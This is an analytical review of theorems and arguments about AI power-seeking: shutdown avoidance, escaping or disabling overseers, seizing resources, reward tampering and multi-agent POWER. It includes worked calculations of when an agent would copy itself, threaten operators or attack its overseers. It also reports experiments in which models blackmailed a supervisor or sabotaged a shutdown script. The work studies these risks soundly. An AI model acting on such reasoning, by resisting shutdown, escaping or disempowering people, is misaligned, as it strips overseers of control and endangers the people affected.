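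This result doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues, because the two results are about different decisions. A robot that stays on can go to whichever room its goal favours, so staying on leaves several possible outcomes and shutting down leaves only one. Gallow finds a similar bias when decisions come in sequence. In one of his cases, Sia can take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will wait on the first day with probability 9/10. When shutdown ends all later choices, it resembles taking the first prize.

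But the option that leads to more choices can also be the one that risks death. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive but ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. All else being equal, if her desires are random, she is much more likely to play, because playing leads to more decisions. Gallow therefore thinks people shouldn't assume that she will probably make choices that promote her survival, unless they know more about the decision she faces.

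He finds three general biases, towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving one's desires and towards having more choices later. He then asks whether any of them would lead Sia to eliminate humanity, and in each case finds considerations on both sides:

- A world without people might be more predictable. But a plan to remove them could depend heavily on how they respond, which would leave more to chance.
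- People might change Sia's desires, so they are a standing threat to her keeping them. They might also help her to satisfy those desires.
- People might end Sia's existence, and with it all her choices. But other agents who think and respond also give her more decisions to make, so a future without them might contain fewer choices.

The point about fewer choices is stronger in Gallow's model than in Turner and colleagues'. Gallow counts all the plans Sia could follow, so every decision another person forces on her adds to the total. An average-optimal policy depends only on lasting outcomes. A chess opponent makes a player take more decisions while reducing what the player can achieve, and an overseer might do the same to an AI system.

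A version of the point does apply to lasting outcomes. An agent that can't undo the disempowerment of people can never again reach an outcome in which people run their own affairs. Locking the owner in for good, like breaking the vase, closes off every outcome that depended on the owner being free. An agent whose only goal was to keep its options open would have some reason to delay doing this.

Gallow also warns against treating "more likely" as "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either. Even if random desires made Sia somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, she might still be unlikely to do either.

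### One action for every way of preventing shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves theorems that don't count goals. He considers an agent that has a shutdown button and can take three actions. If it chooses Leave, it doesn't interfere, and it expects humans to press the button with probability g. Prevent lowers that probability to f, and Cause raises it to h. His First Theorem shows that an agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will choose Prevent if its preferences meet certain conditions.

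"Prevent" covers a wide range of behaviour. Thornley mentions that an AI agent could disable the off switch, make promises or threats, copy itself to new servers or block access to its power source. Some of these actions would take power from people and others would hardly affect them, but the theorem doesn't distinguish between them because each one lowers the probability that the shutdown button is pressed.

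Suppose that staying on is worth 10 to an agent, shutdown is worth 0, and the agent has a 50% chance of being shut down if it does nothing. Doing nothing is then worth 5. If hiding a copy of itself subtracts 1 but lowers the chance of shutdown to 10%, hiding is worth 9 − 1 = 8. If threatening the operators subtracts 3 but lowers the chance to 5%, threatening is worth 9.5 − 3 = 6.5, so the agent will hide. But if the operators are good at finding copies, so that hiding only lowers the chance to 40%, hiding is worth 6 − 1 = 5 and the agent will make threats, which is equally consistent with the theorem.

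The First Theorem also assumes that the agent's action changes only the chance of a press, and not what happens after the button has or hasn't been pressed. Killing the operators would change much of what happens afterwards. Thornley relaxes this assumption for his Third Theorem, which shows that sufficiently patient agents will accept losses now to influence whether the button is pressed later. More patient agents will accept larger losses, so they may consider methods that less patient agents would reject, but they would still prefer an equally effective method with smaller losses.

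Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts most of Thornley's six assumptions for the sake of argument but questions how one of them applies once people have asked the agent to shut down. That assumption is that, all else equal, the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An agent that respects people's wishes might likewise prefer to carry on, but prefer to stop when asked. A request to shut down is also evidence that something will go wrong if the agent continues.

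Thornley argues that it would be hard to reliably train agents to have this kind of aversion. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly obedient agent need not be so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe despite emphatic warnings. They disagree about what goals agents will have, which the theorem doesn't settle. Those goals affect which methods an agent would choose, since an agent with even moderate concern for people might be willing to copy itself but not to threaten anyone.

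In experiments, language models have acted to avoid shutdown, in one case by trying to control a person. Thorstad describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models that asking for the next maths problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of them, including OpenAI's o3, prevented the shutdown and kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs, without trying to control anyone.

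### Slipping away or disabling the overseers

What the proofs predict about disempowerment can depend heavily on the means available to the agent. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent can accept shutdown, escape to somewhere its overseers can't reach, or disable the overseers. Accepting shutdown leads to one lasting end state, escaping leads to ten, and disabling the overseers leads to ten, thirty or five, depending on the version of the example. The agent can choose freely among the end states of whichever option it takes.

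Suppose also that the agent cares only about where it ends up, that both forms of resistance always succeed, and that the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Every end state is then equally likely to be the best, so the share of goals for which an option is best equals the share of end states it leads to.

| End states after disabling | Shutdown is best | Slipping away is best | Disabling is best |
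|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/21 | 10/21 | 10/21 |
| 30 | 1/41 | 10/41 | 30/41 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 10/16 | 5/16 |

In every version, the agent avoids shutdown for 94% to 98% of goals, as one would expect from Corollary 6.14. But the share of goals for which it disables its overseers ranges from 31% to 73%. Knowing that most goals favour avoiding shutdown therefore isn't enough to tell which row of the table applies.

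Turner and colleagues' theorems can support a claim about disempowerment, but only after someone has worked out what an agent could achieve with its overseers out of the way that it couldn't achieve otherwise. In the version with thirty end states, the end states reachable by disabling the overseers include a copy of those reachable by slipping away, so Theorem 6.13 implies that most goals favour disabling. In the version with five, the same theorem gives the opposite result.

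It is hard to count the options an agent would gain or lose by disabling its overseers. It might gain access to laboratories they would have guarded, but lose the use of factories that only they knew how to run. Tarsney makes a related point about power-based predictions in general: an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring.

The example also assumes that the choice is final. If an agent that slips away can come back later and disable the overseers, with all thirty of those end states still available, then slipping away first keeps forty of the forty-one end states reachable. It is therefore an optimal first move for 40/41 of goals, but agents with 30/41 of goals still end up disabling the overseers. Someone who saw only the first move would see nearly every agent leave people alone, including those that would later disable them.

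Disabling the overseers immediately would be just as good for those 30/41 of goals, because delay doesn't reduce the agent's return when γ is 1. An agent whose favourite end state required disabling them might act at once if γ were lower, or if the overseers were getting harder to disable. So an agent that wants to keep its options open has a reason to wait only while waiting preserves them.

### A threat that never goes away

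The strongest argument that shutdown avoidance leads to disempowerment is that avoiding shutdown once may not be enough. If overseers have a 1% chance of shutting the agent down in each period, the chance that it is still running after n periods is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after 100 periods and 5% after 300. As long as the chance of shutdown per period stays constant, the agent will eventually be shut down.

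How much this matters depends on how patient the agent is, which is measured by its discount factor γ. If it gets a reward of 1 in each period until it is shut down, and nothing afterwards, its expected discounted total is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), where p is the chance of shutdown per period.

| Discount rate | Total with a 1% threat | Total with no threat | Share lost to the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 8% |
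| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 | 91% |

An agent with a discount rate of 0.9 has little reason to care about the threat. At 0.999, the agent would do better to end the threat even if this permanently halved its reward, because its expected discounted total would be 500 instead of 91.

Corollary 6.14 applies directly in the limiting case where γ is 1. While the threat lasts, the agent is certain to end up off, like the vacuum whose battery was bound to die. If it can end the threat immediately and with certainty, it can reach other lasting states, so most goals favour ending the threat. This goes well beyond the original result about not pressing one's own off button, because it gives the agent a reason to stop other people from pressing it.

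*The Veto Variable* applies the argument to human oversight in general. People's ability to stop an agent or change its goal at any time reduces what the agent can expect to achieve. The argument doesn't depend on drawing goals at random from a distribution, so Gallow's doubts about such distributions don't affect it. But it does require that the goal takes time to achieve, that the goal doesn't depend on people's existence and welfare, and that the agent sees no benefit in being corrected. An agent could have a reason to keep its overseers if it expected them to catch its mistakes.

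The paper lists four ways for an agent to respond. It can comply, so that people have little reason to intervene. It can also make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the off switch, or remove them. The argument doesn't determine which response the agent will choose, because that depends on each one's drawbacks and how well it works. The paper concedes to Gallow that the argument gives an incentive but doesn't predict what the agent will do.

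Harmless and harmful ways of avoiding shutdown are hardest to separate when an agent influences the people who could shut it down. An agent whose goal really was human welfare couldn't achieve it by destroying humanity, but it might still manipulate the few engineers and regulators able to override it, because their loss would barely reduce everyone's total welfare. People would still have an off switch but would never use it. An agent could also lower the risk of shutdown by behaving well enough that people worried about it less, which would take nothing from anyone.

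Escape could also end the threat. If nobody could ever find or stop the escaped agent, its chance of shutdown would fall to zero, just as if it had disabled its overseers, and it would have no further reason to disable them to survive. Even if the chance instead started at 1% and halved every period, the agent would have about a 98% chance of never being shut down. The argument from eventual shutdown works only if the danger doesn't fade away over time.

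Suppose the threat of shutdown continues after the agent escapes, but at a lower rate, with a 0.1% chance per period that the agent is found and shut down. At a discount rate of 0.999, its expected total is about 500, compared with 1,000 if there were no threat. Suppose it could also attack its overseers, which would end the threat if the attack succeeded but get the agent shut down immediately if it failed. The attack would need at least a 50% chance of success to be worth trying. At a discount rate of 0.9999, the expected total is about 909 with the threat and 10,000 without it, so a 9% chance of success would be enough.

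Extremely patient agents might therefore gamble on removing a threat that less patient agents would tolerate. But this calculation assumes that people are the only danger. If there is also a 0.1% chance per period that the agent's hardware fails permanently, removing its pursuers only extends its expected running time from about 500 periods to 1,000. To be worthwhile, an attack then needs at least a 50% chance of success, however patient the agent is. People may also be the ones who repair the hardware and keep the power stations running. If the chance of failure rose to 0.3% without them, the agent would last only about 333 periods on average, compared with 500 if it stayed in hiding.

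## Do results about resources imply taking what others hold?

An agent hiding from its overseers still needs energy and hardware, and people own or depend on much of what it could use. It might disempower them just by collecting what it needs, even if nobody is trying to switch it off.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved some of the best-known theorems about resources. They take an agent with a given goal and work out when its best plan draws resources from a part of the world the agent doesn't care about. Their model is separate from Turner and colleagues' framework and doesn't count how many goals lead to a given behaviour.

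### A world divided into regions

The model divides the world into a finite number of regions, each with a state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. It has a pool of resources, which it can spread across the regions or keep in reserve. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action changes the region's state and returns some resources to the pool, possibly less or more than the agent put in. Machines and know-how also count as resources, because they widen the agent's choice of actions.

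The agent decides when to stop, and its goal then gives each region a score based on its final state:

total score = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region gets the same score. The agent knows the effects of all its actions and follows a plan with the highest possible total score.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a *cheap lunch* as a plan for one region in which every step returns at least what the agent put in, and at least one step yields something new. They give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later pay it back. (The formal definition is stricter than this example, since it doesn't allow even a temporary loss.)

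Their second theorem concerns a region i to which the agent is indifferent. Let u be the best score the agent can get from all the other regions without drawing anything from region i. The theorem assumes that region i offers a "cheap lunch", that the agent has enough resources to take it alongside its plans elsewhere, and that the resources gained would let the agent score more than u in the other regions. Every optimal plan then includes at least one action that yields new resources from region i.

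A plan that draws nothing from region i scores at most u in the other regions, while the plan with the cheap lunch scores more than u there. Both plans get the same score from region i because the agent is indifferent to it, so a plan that draws nothing from region i can't be optimal.

### A workshop and a forest

Suppose an agent wants as many statues as possible in its workshop. Each statue takes one unit of energy, and the agent starts with 10 units. A nearby forest, which the agent doesn't care about, contains firewood that would provide 6 units. If collecting all the wood takes 2 units, the agent gains a net 4 units and can make 14 statues instead of 10, so its best plan is to take the wood. The result changes as collecting the wood takes more energy.

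| Cost of collecting the wood | Statues if the agent takes it | Statues if it leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 9 | 10 |

At a cost of 6 the two plans are equally good, and above that the agent does better to leave the forest alone.

Larger resources elsewhere don't change this comparison. Suppose there is also a desert where the agent can use up 10 units to collect 100 units of solar energy. It can then make 100 statues without the wood and 104 with it, so the forest is still worth 4 statues. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this reasoning against the physicist Frank Tipler, who claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

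Their reply depends partly on how the model treats time. The agent can act in every region at once, and only the final state counts, so work in the forest never delays work in the desert. An agent that could build only a few harvesters at a time would send them to the desert first and might not reach the forest for years. This would put off the loss of the forest but not necessarily prevent it.

The agent's goal matters too. If it wanted exactly 10 statues, it would have no use for more energy, so taking the wood would be no better than leaving it. Or suppose it cares about the forest, and an intact forest is worth as much to it as 3 statues, while a felled one is worth nothing. At a collection cost of 2, the agent still fells the trees, because it gains 4 statues and loses the equivalent of 3. If the forest were worth 5 statues, it would leave the trees standing. The third theorem shows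 more generally that the agent still draws on the region if its gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to its score.

### What stands for people in the model?

The paper introduces people in an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of slots, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it may weight some regions more than others. People live in region h.

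Suppose region h contains 1, 0, 1 and the only other region contains 0, 0, 0. If the agent gives region h no weight, it burns all three slots in region h and uses the energy to fill the other region with 1s, for a score of 3. Without touching region h, it could score only 1. If it gives region h twice the weight of the other region, it burns two slots in the other region to turn region h's 0 into a 1.

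Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, whatever its values are, the agent doesn't leave region h alone. A highly weighted region that was already full of 1s would be an exception. An agent that strips a region is very different from one that spends its own resources improving it in a way the inhabitants dislike, even though people who wanted to keep the 0 lose it in both cases.

The people are only part of the region's state. They have preferences about what happens there, but they make no choices. The region's fixed rules can include some resistance. For example, if foresters defend the trees, the agent might have to use 7 units of resources instead of 2 to take the wood, which would be enough to protect it. But the foresters can't bargain with the agent or change their tactics in anticipation of an attack.

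Retaliation is even harder to represent, because one region can affect another only through the agent's resources. The foresters can destroy whatever the agent brings into the forest, but they can't attack the workshop. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention that one could add a rule that removes all the agent's effective actions when certain regions enter certain states. That would give people a way to defeat the agent, but they consider such additions somewhat ad hoc. They acknowledge that their model handles other agents only if the main agent can predict the results of its actions in the regions where those agents live.

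The paper argues that stripping the Earth of its resources would probably be worthwhile for an agent. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and living matter stores another 10⁸ joules per square metre on average. These figures measure the energy available, but the theorem depends on how much is left after subtracting the resources the agent uses to get it. In an inhabited region, those include the resources needed to overcome the inhabitants, which the paper does not estimate.

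### Unclaimed, traded and seized resources

The second theorem implies that the agent gets something new from the region, but it doesn't imply any particular way of getting it. The agent could gather firewood that nobody uses, buy wood from the foresters, or take it from them by force. Buying counts because the agent pays and gets wood it didn't have before.

Suppose the foresters own all 6 units of wood and will sell 4 of them for tools that take the agent 1 unit of energy to make. Buying then gives the agent a net gain of 3 units. Seizing all the wood gives it 6 units minus the cost of overcoming the foresters, so seizing is better only if that cost is below 3 units. At a cost of 4, seizing would still give a net gain of 2 units, so the theorem applies and the agent's best plan must draw on the forest. But that plan is to buy the wood, and the foresters may welcome the tools.

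Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model predicts that agents will trade as long as trade brings in more than force. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser had argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because trade and cooperation are useful for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this holds only while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent with what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage* could take far more than people would sell. So the prediction that an agent will seize resources comes from an assumption about relative strength, which the theorems don't establish.

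The agent might also need the foresters' labour. If they replant the trees and offer the same deal every year, trade brings in 9 units over three years, while a single seizure brings in at most 6. A patient agent would then gain more by trading, unless it could run the forest without them. If it could produce a net 4 units a year by itself, it would eventually gain more by taking over, however many units it lost in the takeover.

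Collecting resources that nobody owns can still harm people who depend on them. An agent that put enough solar collectors between the Sun and the Earth would take no one's property, but crops would fail. Bostrom's probes in an empty universe, by contrast, take nothing from anyone. Predicting disempowerment therefore requires knowing whether people need a resource, as well as whether they have claimed it.

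### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

In 2020, Turner conjectured that goals out of line with what people want tend to have optimal policies that cause catastrophes because those policies seek power. He called this informal claim about competition for resources the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*. He defined a catastrophe for an agent as something that destroys its ability to get what it wants, so a catastrophe for humanity is much the same as disempowerment.

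In one of Turner's examples, an intruder takes over a settlement, fortifies it and guards it. The intruder can now do almost anything with the land, including handing it back, while the person who built the settlement can do very little with it. In another, two agents called Ogre and Giant are each rewarded for their own power. Their reward functions are identical, but they compete because each could achieve more if the other controlled less. Turner thought the same reasoning would apply to most agents, even though few value power for its own sake. A machine that makes paperclips and one that makes staples could start on opposite sides of the world and still end up fighting over the same metal.

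He allowed for exceptions. An agent whose goal is best served by doing nothing is harmless, even if its goal isn't what people wanted. An agent whose goal is to hurt people is dangerous even if it doesn't need power. The conjecture also applies only to agents that act in the real world or in a similarly complex environment shared with others. It doesn't cover an agent that plays perfect noughts and crosses, because the game contains nothing to take over.

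Turner supported the conjecture by further claiming that people can still get much of what they want as long as they keep control of the future, and that an agent would realistically have a reason to take that control away only if doing so gave it more power to pursue its own goal. If both claims are true, they explain why a catastrophe would involve a loss of power, but they don't show that most agents would cause a catastrophe.

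The prediction assumes that agents get in each other's way. This is convincing for Ogre and Giant, since each wants as much power as possible and they can't both control everything. It is less convincing for an agent that can get what it needs from unclaimed resources or trade. If two factories want the same metal, it may run out, but anyone arguing from competition has to show that it will run out before the factories have enough, and that fighting over what remains is better for them than buying it.

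### Securing a reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a reason why an agent that learns from rewards might never have enough resources. Suppose people give an agent a high reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world, and leave it to find out what satisfied them. Two explanations fit everything the agent has observed: the reward depends on the state of the world, or it depends only on the signal that reaches the agent.

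The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets a reward when its camera detects a smiling person. To find out whether the reward depends on real smiles or only on what the camera detects, the agent could glue a photograph of a smile onto the camera. If the rewards keep coming, it has learned that it doesn't need real smiles. After this kind of tampering, which researchers sometimes call *wireheading*, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from removing the photograph, and might eliminate a person who could.

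The argument makes six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts on them rationally.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the hypothesis that only the signal matters.
4. It can test the two hypotheses at little cost.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
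6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent has a reason to experiment with its reward signal. The last two extend the argument to conflict with people, because they imply that there is probably some way to secure the signal against human interference and that the agent would probably win the contest for control.

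The step from securing the signal to taking people's resources needs the further premise that extra energy always makes the reward a little safer. Cohen, quoted by the University of Oxford, says the agent can always use more energy to protect its sensors better. It would go to extraordinary lengths to guard against even the remote chance of a comet strike. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, they write that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

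This argument doesn't rely on drawing goals at random, and it covers agents whose designers rewarded them for something harmless. It also explains why abundant unclaimed energy might not protect people, since the agent's demand has no upper limit. But each addition to the fortress is worth less than the one before, while taking energy from people may be risky. Suppose the fortress has a 0.1% chance of ever failing, and adding people's energy would reduce this to 0.05%. If a fight over that energy carried more than about a 0.05% risk of defeat, the agent would do better to leave it alone. So for the last units of energy, the sixth assumption has to mean that the agent is almost certain to win. Like the forest example, the argument predicts seizure only if the agent loses little by using force.

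People could also prevent the conflict by making one of the earlier assumptions false. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to do this but have concerns about each. One is to build agents that care only about the near future. An experiment with the reward signal would take up much of the time such an agent cares about, so the fourth assumption may fail. Another is to train agents to imitate people. The third assumption may also fail for an agent that has only played simulated chess, since it would have little reason to form hypotheses about the computer running the game.

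### How special are these worlds?

Tarsney objects that power-seeking theorems make substantial assumptions about an agent's decisions. The objection also applies to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result, which requires separate regions and particular rules for how resources produce more resources. Bostrom's thesis was about a wide range of situations, so a result for one type of world gives it only limited support.

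One of Tarsney's theorems shows that part of the result holds more widely. He describes an agent's options as a set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose that having more money, energy or computing power expands this set in every direction, so that the agent can improve its chances of any outcome it might want. Then every agent that prefers some outcomes to others would choose to have more, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. This doesn't require any regions, although Tarsney warns that treating real resources this way involves quite a bit of idealisation. But the theorem is about the value of having resources, and the proof is the same whether the agent finds, buys or steals them. He adds that power in his sense isn't inherently rivalrous.

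Thorstad is more concerned with the agent's values than with the regions. He finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat it badly, and is more interested in agents that do care about people. For these agents, he argues, the third theorem shows only that they would sometimes move resources from one place to another, which most decision-makers can and should do. To support a prediction of catastrophe, Benson-Tilsen and Soares would have to show that an agent is likely to face a trade-off in which it prefers to take enough resources to disempower humanity permanently.

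Thorstad also points out that somebody has to choose the weights in the Bit Universe, and that human designers would naturally give a high weight to the region where people live. The agent would then move resources into that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could reply that a high weight isn't enough if the agent is wrong about what people want there, as when it turns 1, 0, 1 into 1, 1, 1. Thorstad grants that the complexity of human preferences is an important issue, but he doesn't think the theorems contribute much to it.

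His other suggestions include limiting how much value the agent can place on any outcome and having it ignore actions that people would probably judge catastrophic. The third theorem helps show when limiting value would work. If the agent could always gain more by making more statues, no fixed amount of concern for the forest would be sure to protect it. But if statues beyond the first thousand added no value, a forest worth more than a thousand statues would be safe from the workshop.

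Benson-Tilsen and Soares could accept much of this, since they don't claim that powerful AI systems are necessarily dangerous. They recommend either not building agents that maximise a goal in this way or giving them the right incentives about the places where people live. But they deny that an agent would leave people alone by default. Their disagreement with Thorstad is therefore largely about how difficult the remedies are. A theorem about an agent with a given goal can't settle that question.

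Thorstad also complains that power-seeking theorems in general treat agents as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. This complaint seems to apply to the agent that glues a photograph to its camera as well. Cohen and colleagues could answer that the agent may know people wanted real smiles but get more reward by ignoring this. Thorstad recognises that understanding a moral reason is different from acting on it, but he thinks that anyone who expects advanced agents to lack the motivation to act on moral reasons has to argue for that claim.

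Neither objection addresses the forest example's assumption that overcoming the foresters takes a fixed amount of resources, which the agent knows in advance. Real foresters who heard that an agent had seized the next valley might hire guards, refuse to sell, burn the wood before the agent arrived, or offer better terms. The resources needed to seize their wood would then depend on what they expected the agent to do, and the agent's best plan would depend on how it expected them to respond.

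## What happens to power when the other agents are players too?

If the foresters and the agent respond to each other, a model has to treat both as players in a game. Stavrianos and Turner (2021) extend the definition of POWER to such games in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. They hoped to make precise the intuition behind the catastrophic convergence conjecture.

Their opening example is a team project in which each member has a goal for the finished work. How much one member can achieve depends on the rest of the team. That member's POWER is highest if the others carry out the member's every instruction and lowest if they sabotage everything the member does. More often, the others pursue their own goals, which partly agree with the member's.

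### POWER in a Bayesian game

Stavrianos and Turner use a type of model called a *Bayesian game*, which runs as follows:

1. Each player receives a private *type*, which determines the player's goal. The types come from a probability distribution that everybody knows.
2. All the players choose their actions at the same time.
3. Each player receives a reward that depends on the player's own type and on everyone's actions.

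A player's *strategy* specifies what to do for each type the player might have, and it can include choosing at random. Write σ for the full list of strategies and σ₋ᵢ for everyone's strategies except player i's. Let fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be the reward that player i can expect from action aᵢ when i's type is tᵢ and the others follow σ₋ᵢ. Then

POWER(i, σ) = average over tᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ]

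In other words, we hold the other players' strategies fixed, find the best expected reward for each goal that player i might have, and average the results. The formula doesn't need a discount rate because the game has only one round.

Turner had first thought of defining a player's power as what the player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts to prevent it. The published definition takes the others' strategies as they are, so someone with careless opponents can have a lot of POWER while being able to guarantee very little. (Oberman's measure of a person's power is closer to Turner's first idea, and Edouard Harris later defined two-agent POWER in a different way for use in simulations.)

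### The constant-sum theorem

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. Stavrianos and Turner prove that in such a game

POWER(1, σ) + POWER(2, σ) + … + POWER(n, σ) ≥ c

The two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

1. For any type, a player's best action gives at least as much expected reward as the player's actual strategy.
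2. Averaging over types, each player's POWER is at least the reward that the player actually expects.
3. The expected rewards of all the players add up to c, because the rewards add up to c in every outcome. The total POWER is therefore at least c.
4. The total equals c only if nobody falls short of their best expected reward for any type that can occur, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a Bayesian game.

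In matching pennies, for example, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice gets 1 if the choices match, Bob gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so their payoffs always sum to 1. Each player has only one possible goal.

| Alice's strategy | Bob's strategy | Alice's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mixes evenly | Always heads | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
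| Mixes evenly | Mixes evenly | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first row, Alice wins every time. Bob still has a POWER of 1, because he could win every time by switching to tails. In the second row, Bob can't expect more than 1/2, but Alice could win every time by playing heads. In the last row, neither can improve on 1/2, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The amount by which the total exceeds c measures the players' combined ability to exploit each other's mistakes. Stavrianos and Turner give the example of two chess beginners. Only one can win, but each is playing badly enough that the other could win with the right moves, so both have the power to win. If they learned to play perfectly, this surplus would disappear.

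Stavrianos and Turner suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. This holds from the first row of the table to the last, but not for every improvement along the way. In the second row, Alice could win every time by always playing heads. If she does, her expected reward doubles, but Bob can then exploit her, so total POWER rises from 1.5 to 2. Total POWER falls when players become harder to exploit, which doesn't always happen when they do better against their current opponent.

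### Does anyone in the game disempower anyone else?

When Bob learns to mix heads and tails, Alice's POWER falls from 1 to 1/2 because she can no longer count on his mistakes. But she can still play heads or tails, and Bob hasn't interfered with her. People who fear disempowerment by AI systems are worried about more than an opponent who plays well.

In this formula, a player's POWER depends only on the other players' strategies. Bob can therefore lower Alice's POWER, but he can't raise his own while her strategy stays the same. Stavrianos and Turner draw a general principle of *power-scarcity* from the theorem, that gaining POWER tends to come at another player's expense. But within a single round of their game, no player can gain POWER by their own action, so the theorem doesn't describe anyone seeking it.

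The players also choose at once from fixed lists of actions, so nobody can remove another player from the game or limit what they can do later. A game can imitate such a move through its rewards. If Alice has a third action, taping Bob's penny to the table and winning automatically, then at equilibrium her POWER is 1 and Bob's is 0. Without that action, each has 1/2. The total is 1 in both games, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish a game in which Alice disempowers Bob from one in which she doesn't.

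Complete conflict does give Alice a reason to use the tape, because anything that lowers Bob's expected reward raises hers. But the theorem assumes this conflict. The first two steps of the proof hold in any game, and they imply that at any Nash equilibrium a player's POWER equals their expected reward. Power at equilibrium is therefore rivalrous exactly when rewards are, and in a constant-sum game rewards are rivalrous by definition.

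The assumption is also more restrictive than it looks, because Stavrianos and Turner require the rewards to add up to c for every combination of types. If Alice's type changed while Bob's type and both actions stayed the same, Bob's reward wouldn't change, so hers couldn't either. Her type would then not affect her rewards, and averaging over her possible goals would achieve nothing.

The proof still works if the condition applies only to combinations of types that can occur. The players' goals can then vary, but with two players they must come in opposed pairs, as when a coin toss decides which of Alice and Bob wants the pennies to match. If the players drew their goals independently from a continuous range, as agents do in many of the examples about shutdown, the goals would almost never be exactly opposed. So the theorem can't be combined with the results about most goals to show that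 an agent with a randomly drawn goal would be in complete conflict with people.

Turner mentions one kind of power over others that the definition leaves out. In the game of Chicken, two drivers drive straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can force the other to swerve by convincing him that he will tear off his own steering wheel. He wins by giving up an option that the single-agent theorems might suggest he should keep. Turner considered this an intriguing problem but outside the scope of his work.

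### Is the theorem obvious?

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi commented on the post that he was "a bit underwhelmed". He didn't think the work was wrong, but it seemed to formalize a point he found obvious, that playing better in a constant-sum game leaves the other players less able to get what they want.

Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious to him. He had expected the players' POWER to add up to the same total whatever strategies they used, and he didn't believe the theorem when Stavrianos first proposed it. He was most excited about proving a version of the old intuition that if people's goals conflict, then after some point one person can gain power only if others lose it. Stavrianos answered that the constant-sum case was only one end of a larger project, in which he hoped to show how the scarcity of power depends on the similarity of the players' goals. Such a result might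 imply that an AI system has a reason to compete with people for power even if its goals are merely unrelated to theirs.

Shimi then reread the proof and realised that he had been thinking of power as the chance that a player will win. POWER is how well a player could do if everyone else's strategy stayed fixed, so several players can have the power to win at once. This made him somewhat more interested in the definition, but he still thought that one definition and one theorem needed a better explanation of why they mattered.

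Shimi's first reaction was largely right about the mathematics. Researchers who train programs to play games already had a measure called *NashConv*, which *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) defines as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. In a constant-sum game, this sum equals the surplus of POWER over c. The closely related measure of *exploitability* also predates the post. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) uses it to measure how far strategies are from a Nash equilibrium, where it reaches its minimum of 0. Stavrianos and Turner added the interpretation of these quantities as power.

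Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, questioned that interpretation. He found it odd that the total grows as everyone plays worse, since two incompetent players of a zero-sum game are together no better off than two good ones. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. In the second row of the table, Alice would have two thirds of the power and Bob one third. Turner thought that forcing the shares to add up to a constant would be misleading, because the change in the total reflects something real. Both seem to have a point, since the surplus is real but consists of opportunities that the players can't all use, as Alice and Bob can't both win the same round.

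### Sharing a fixed stock of resources

People often call a situation zero-sum when there is a fixed amount of some resource, such as land or energy. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* explains that in game theory the term instead describes payoffs, which represent how much each player values the outcomes. A transfer that is zero-sum in resources is often far from zero-sum in value.

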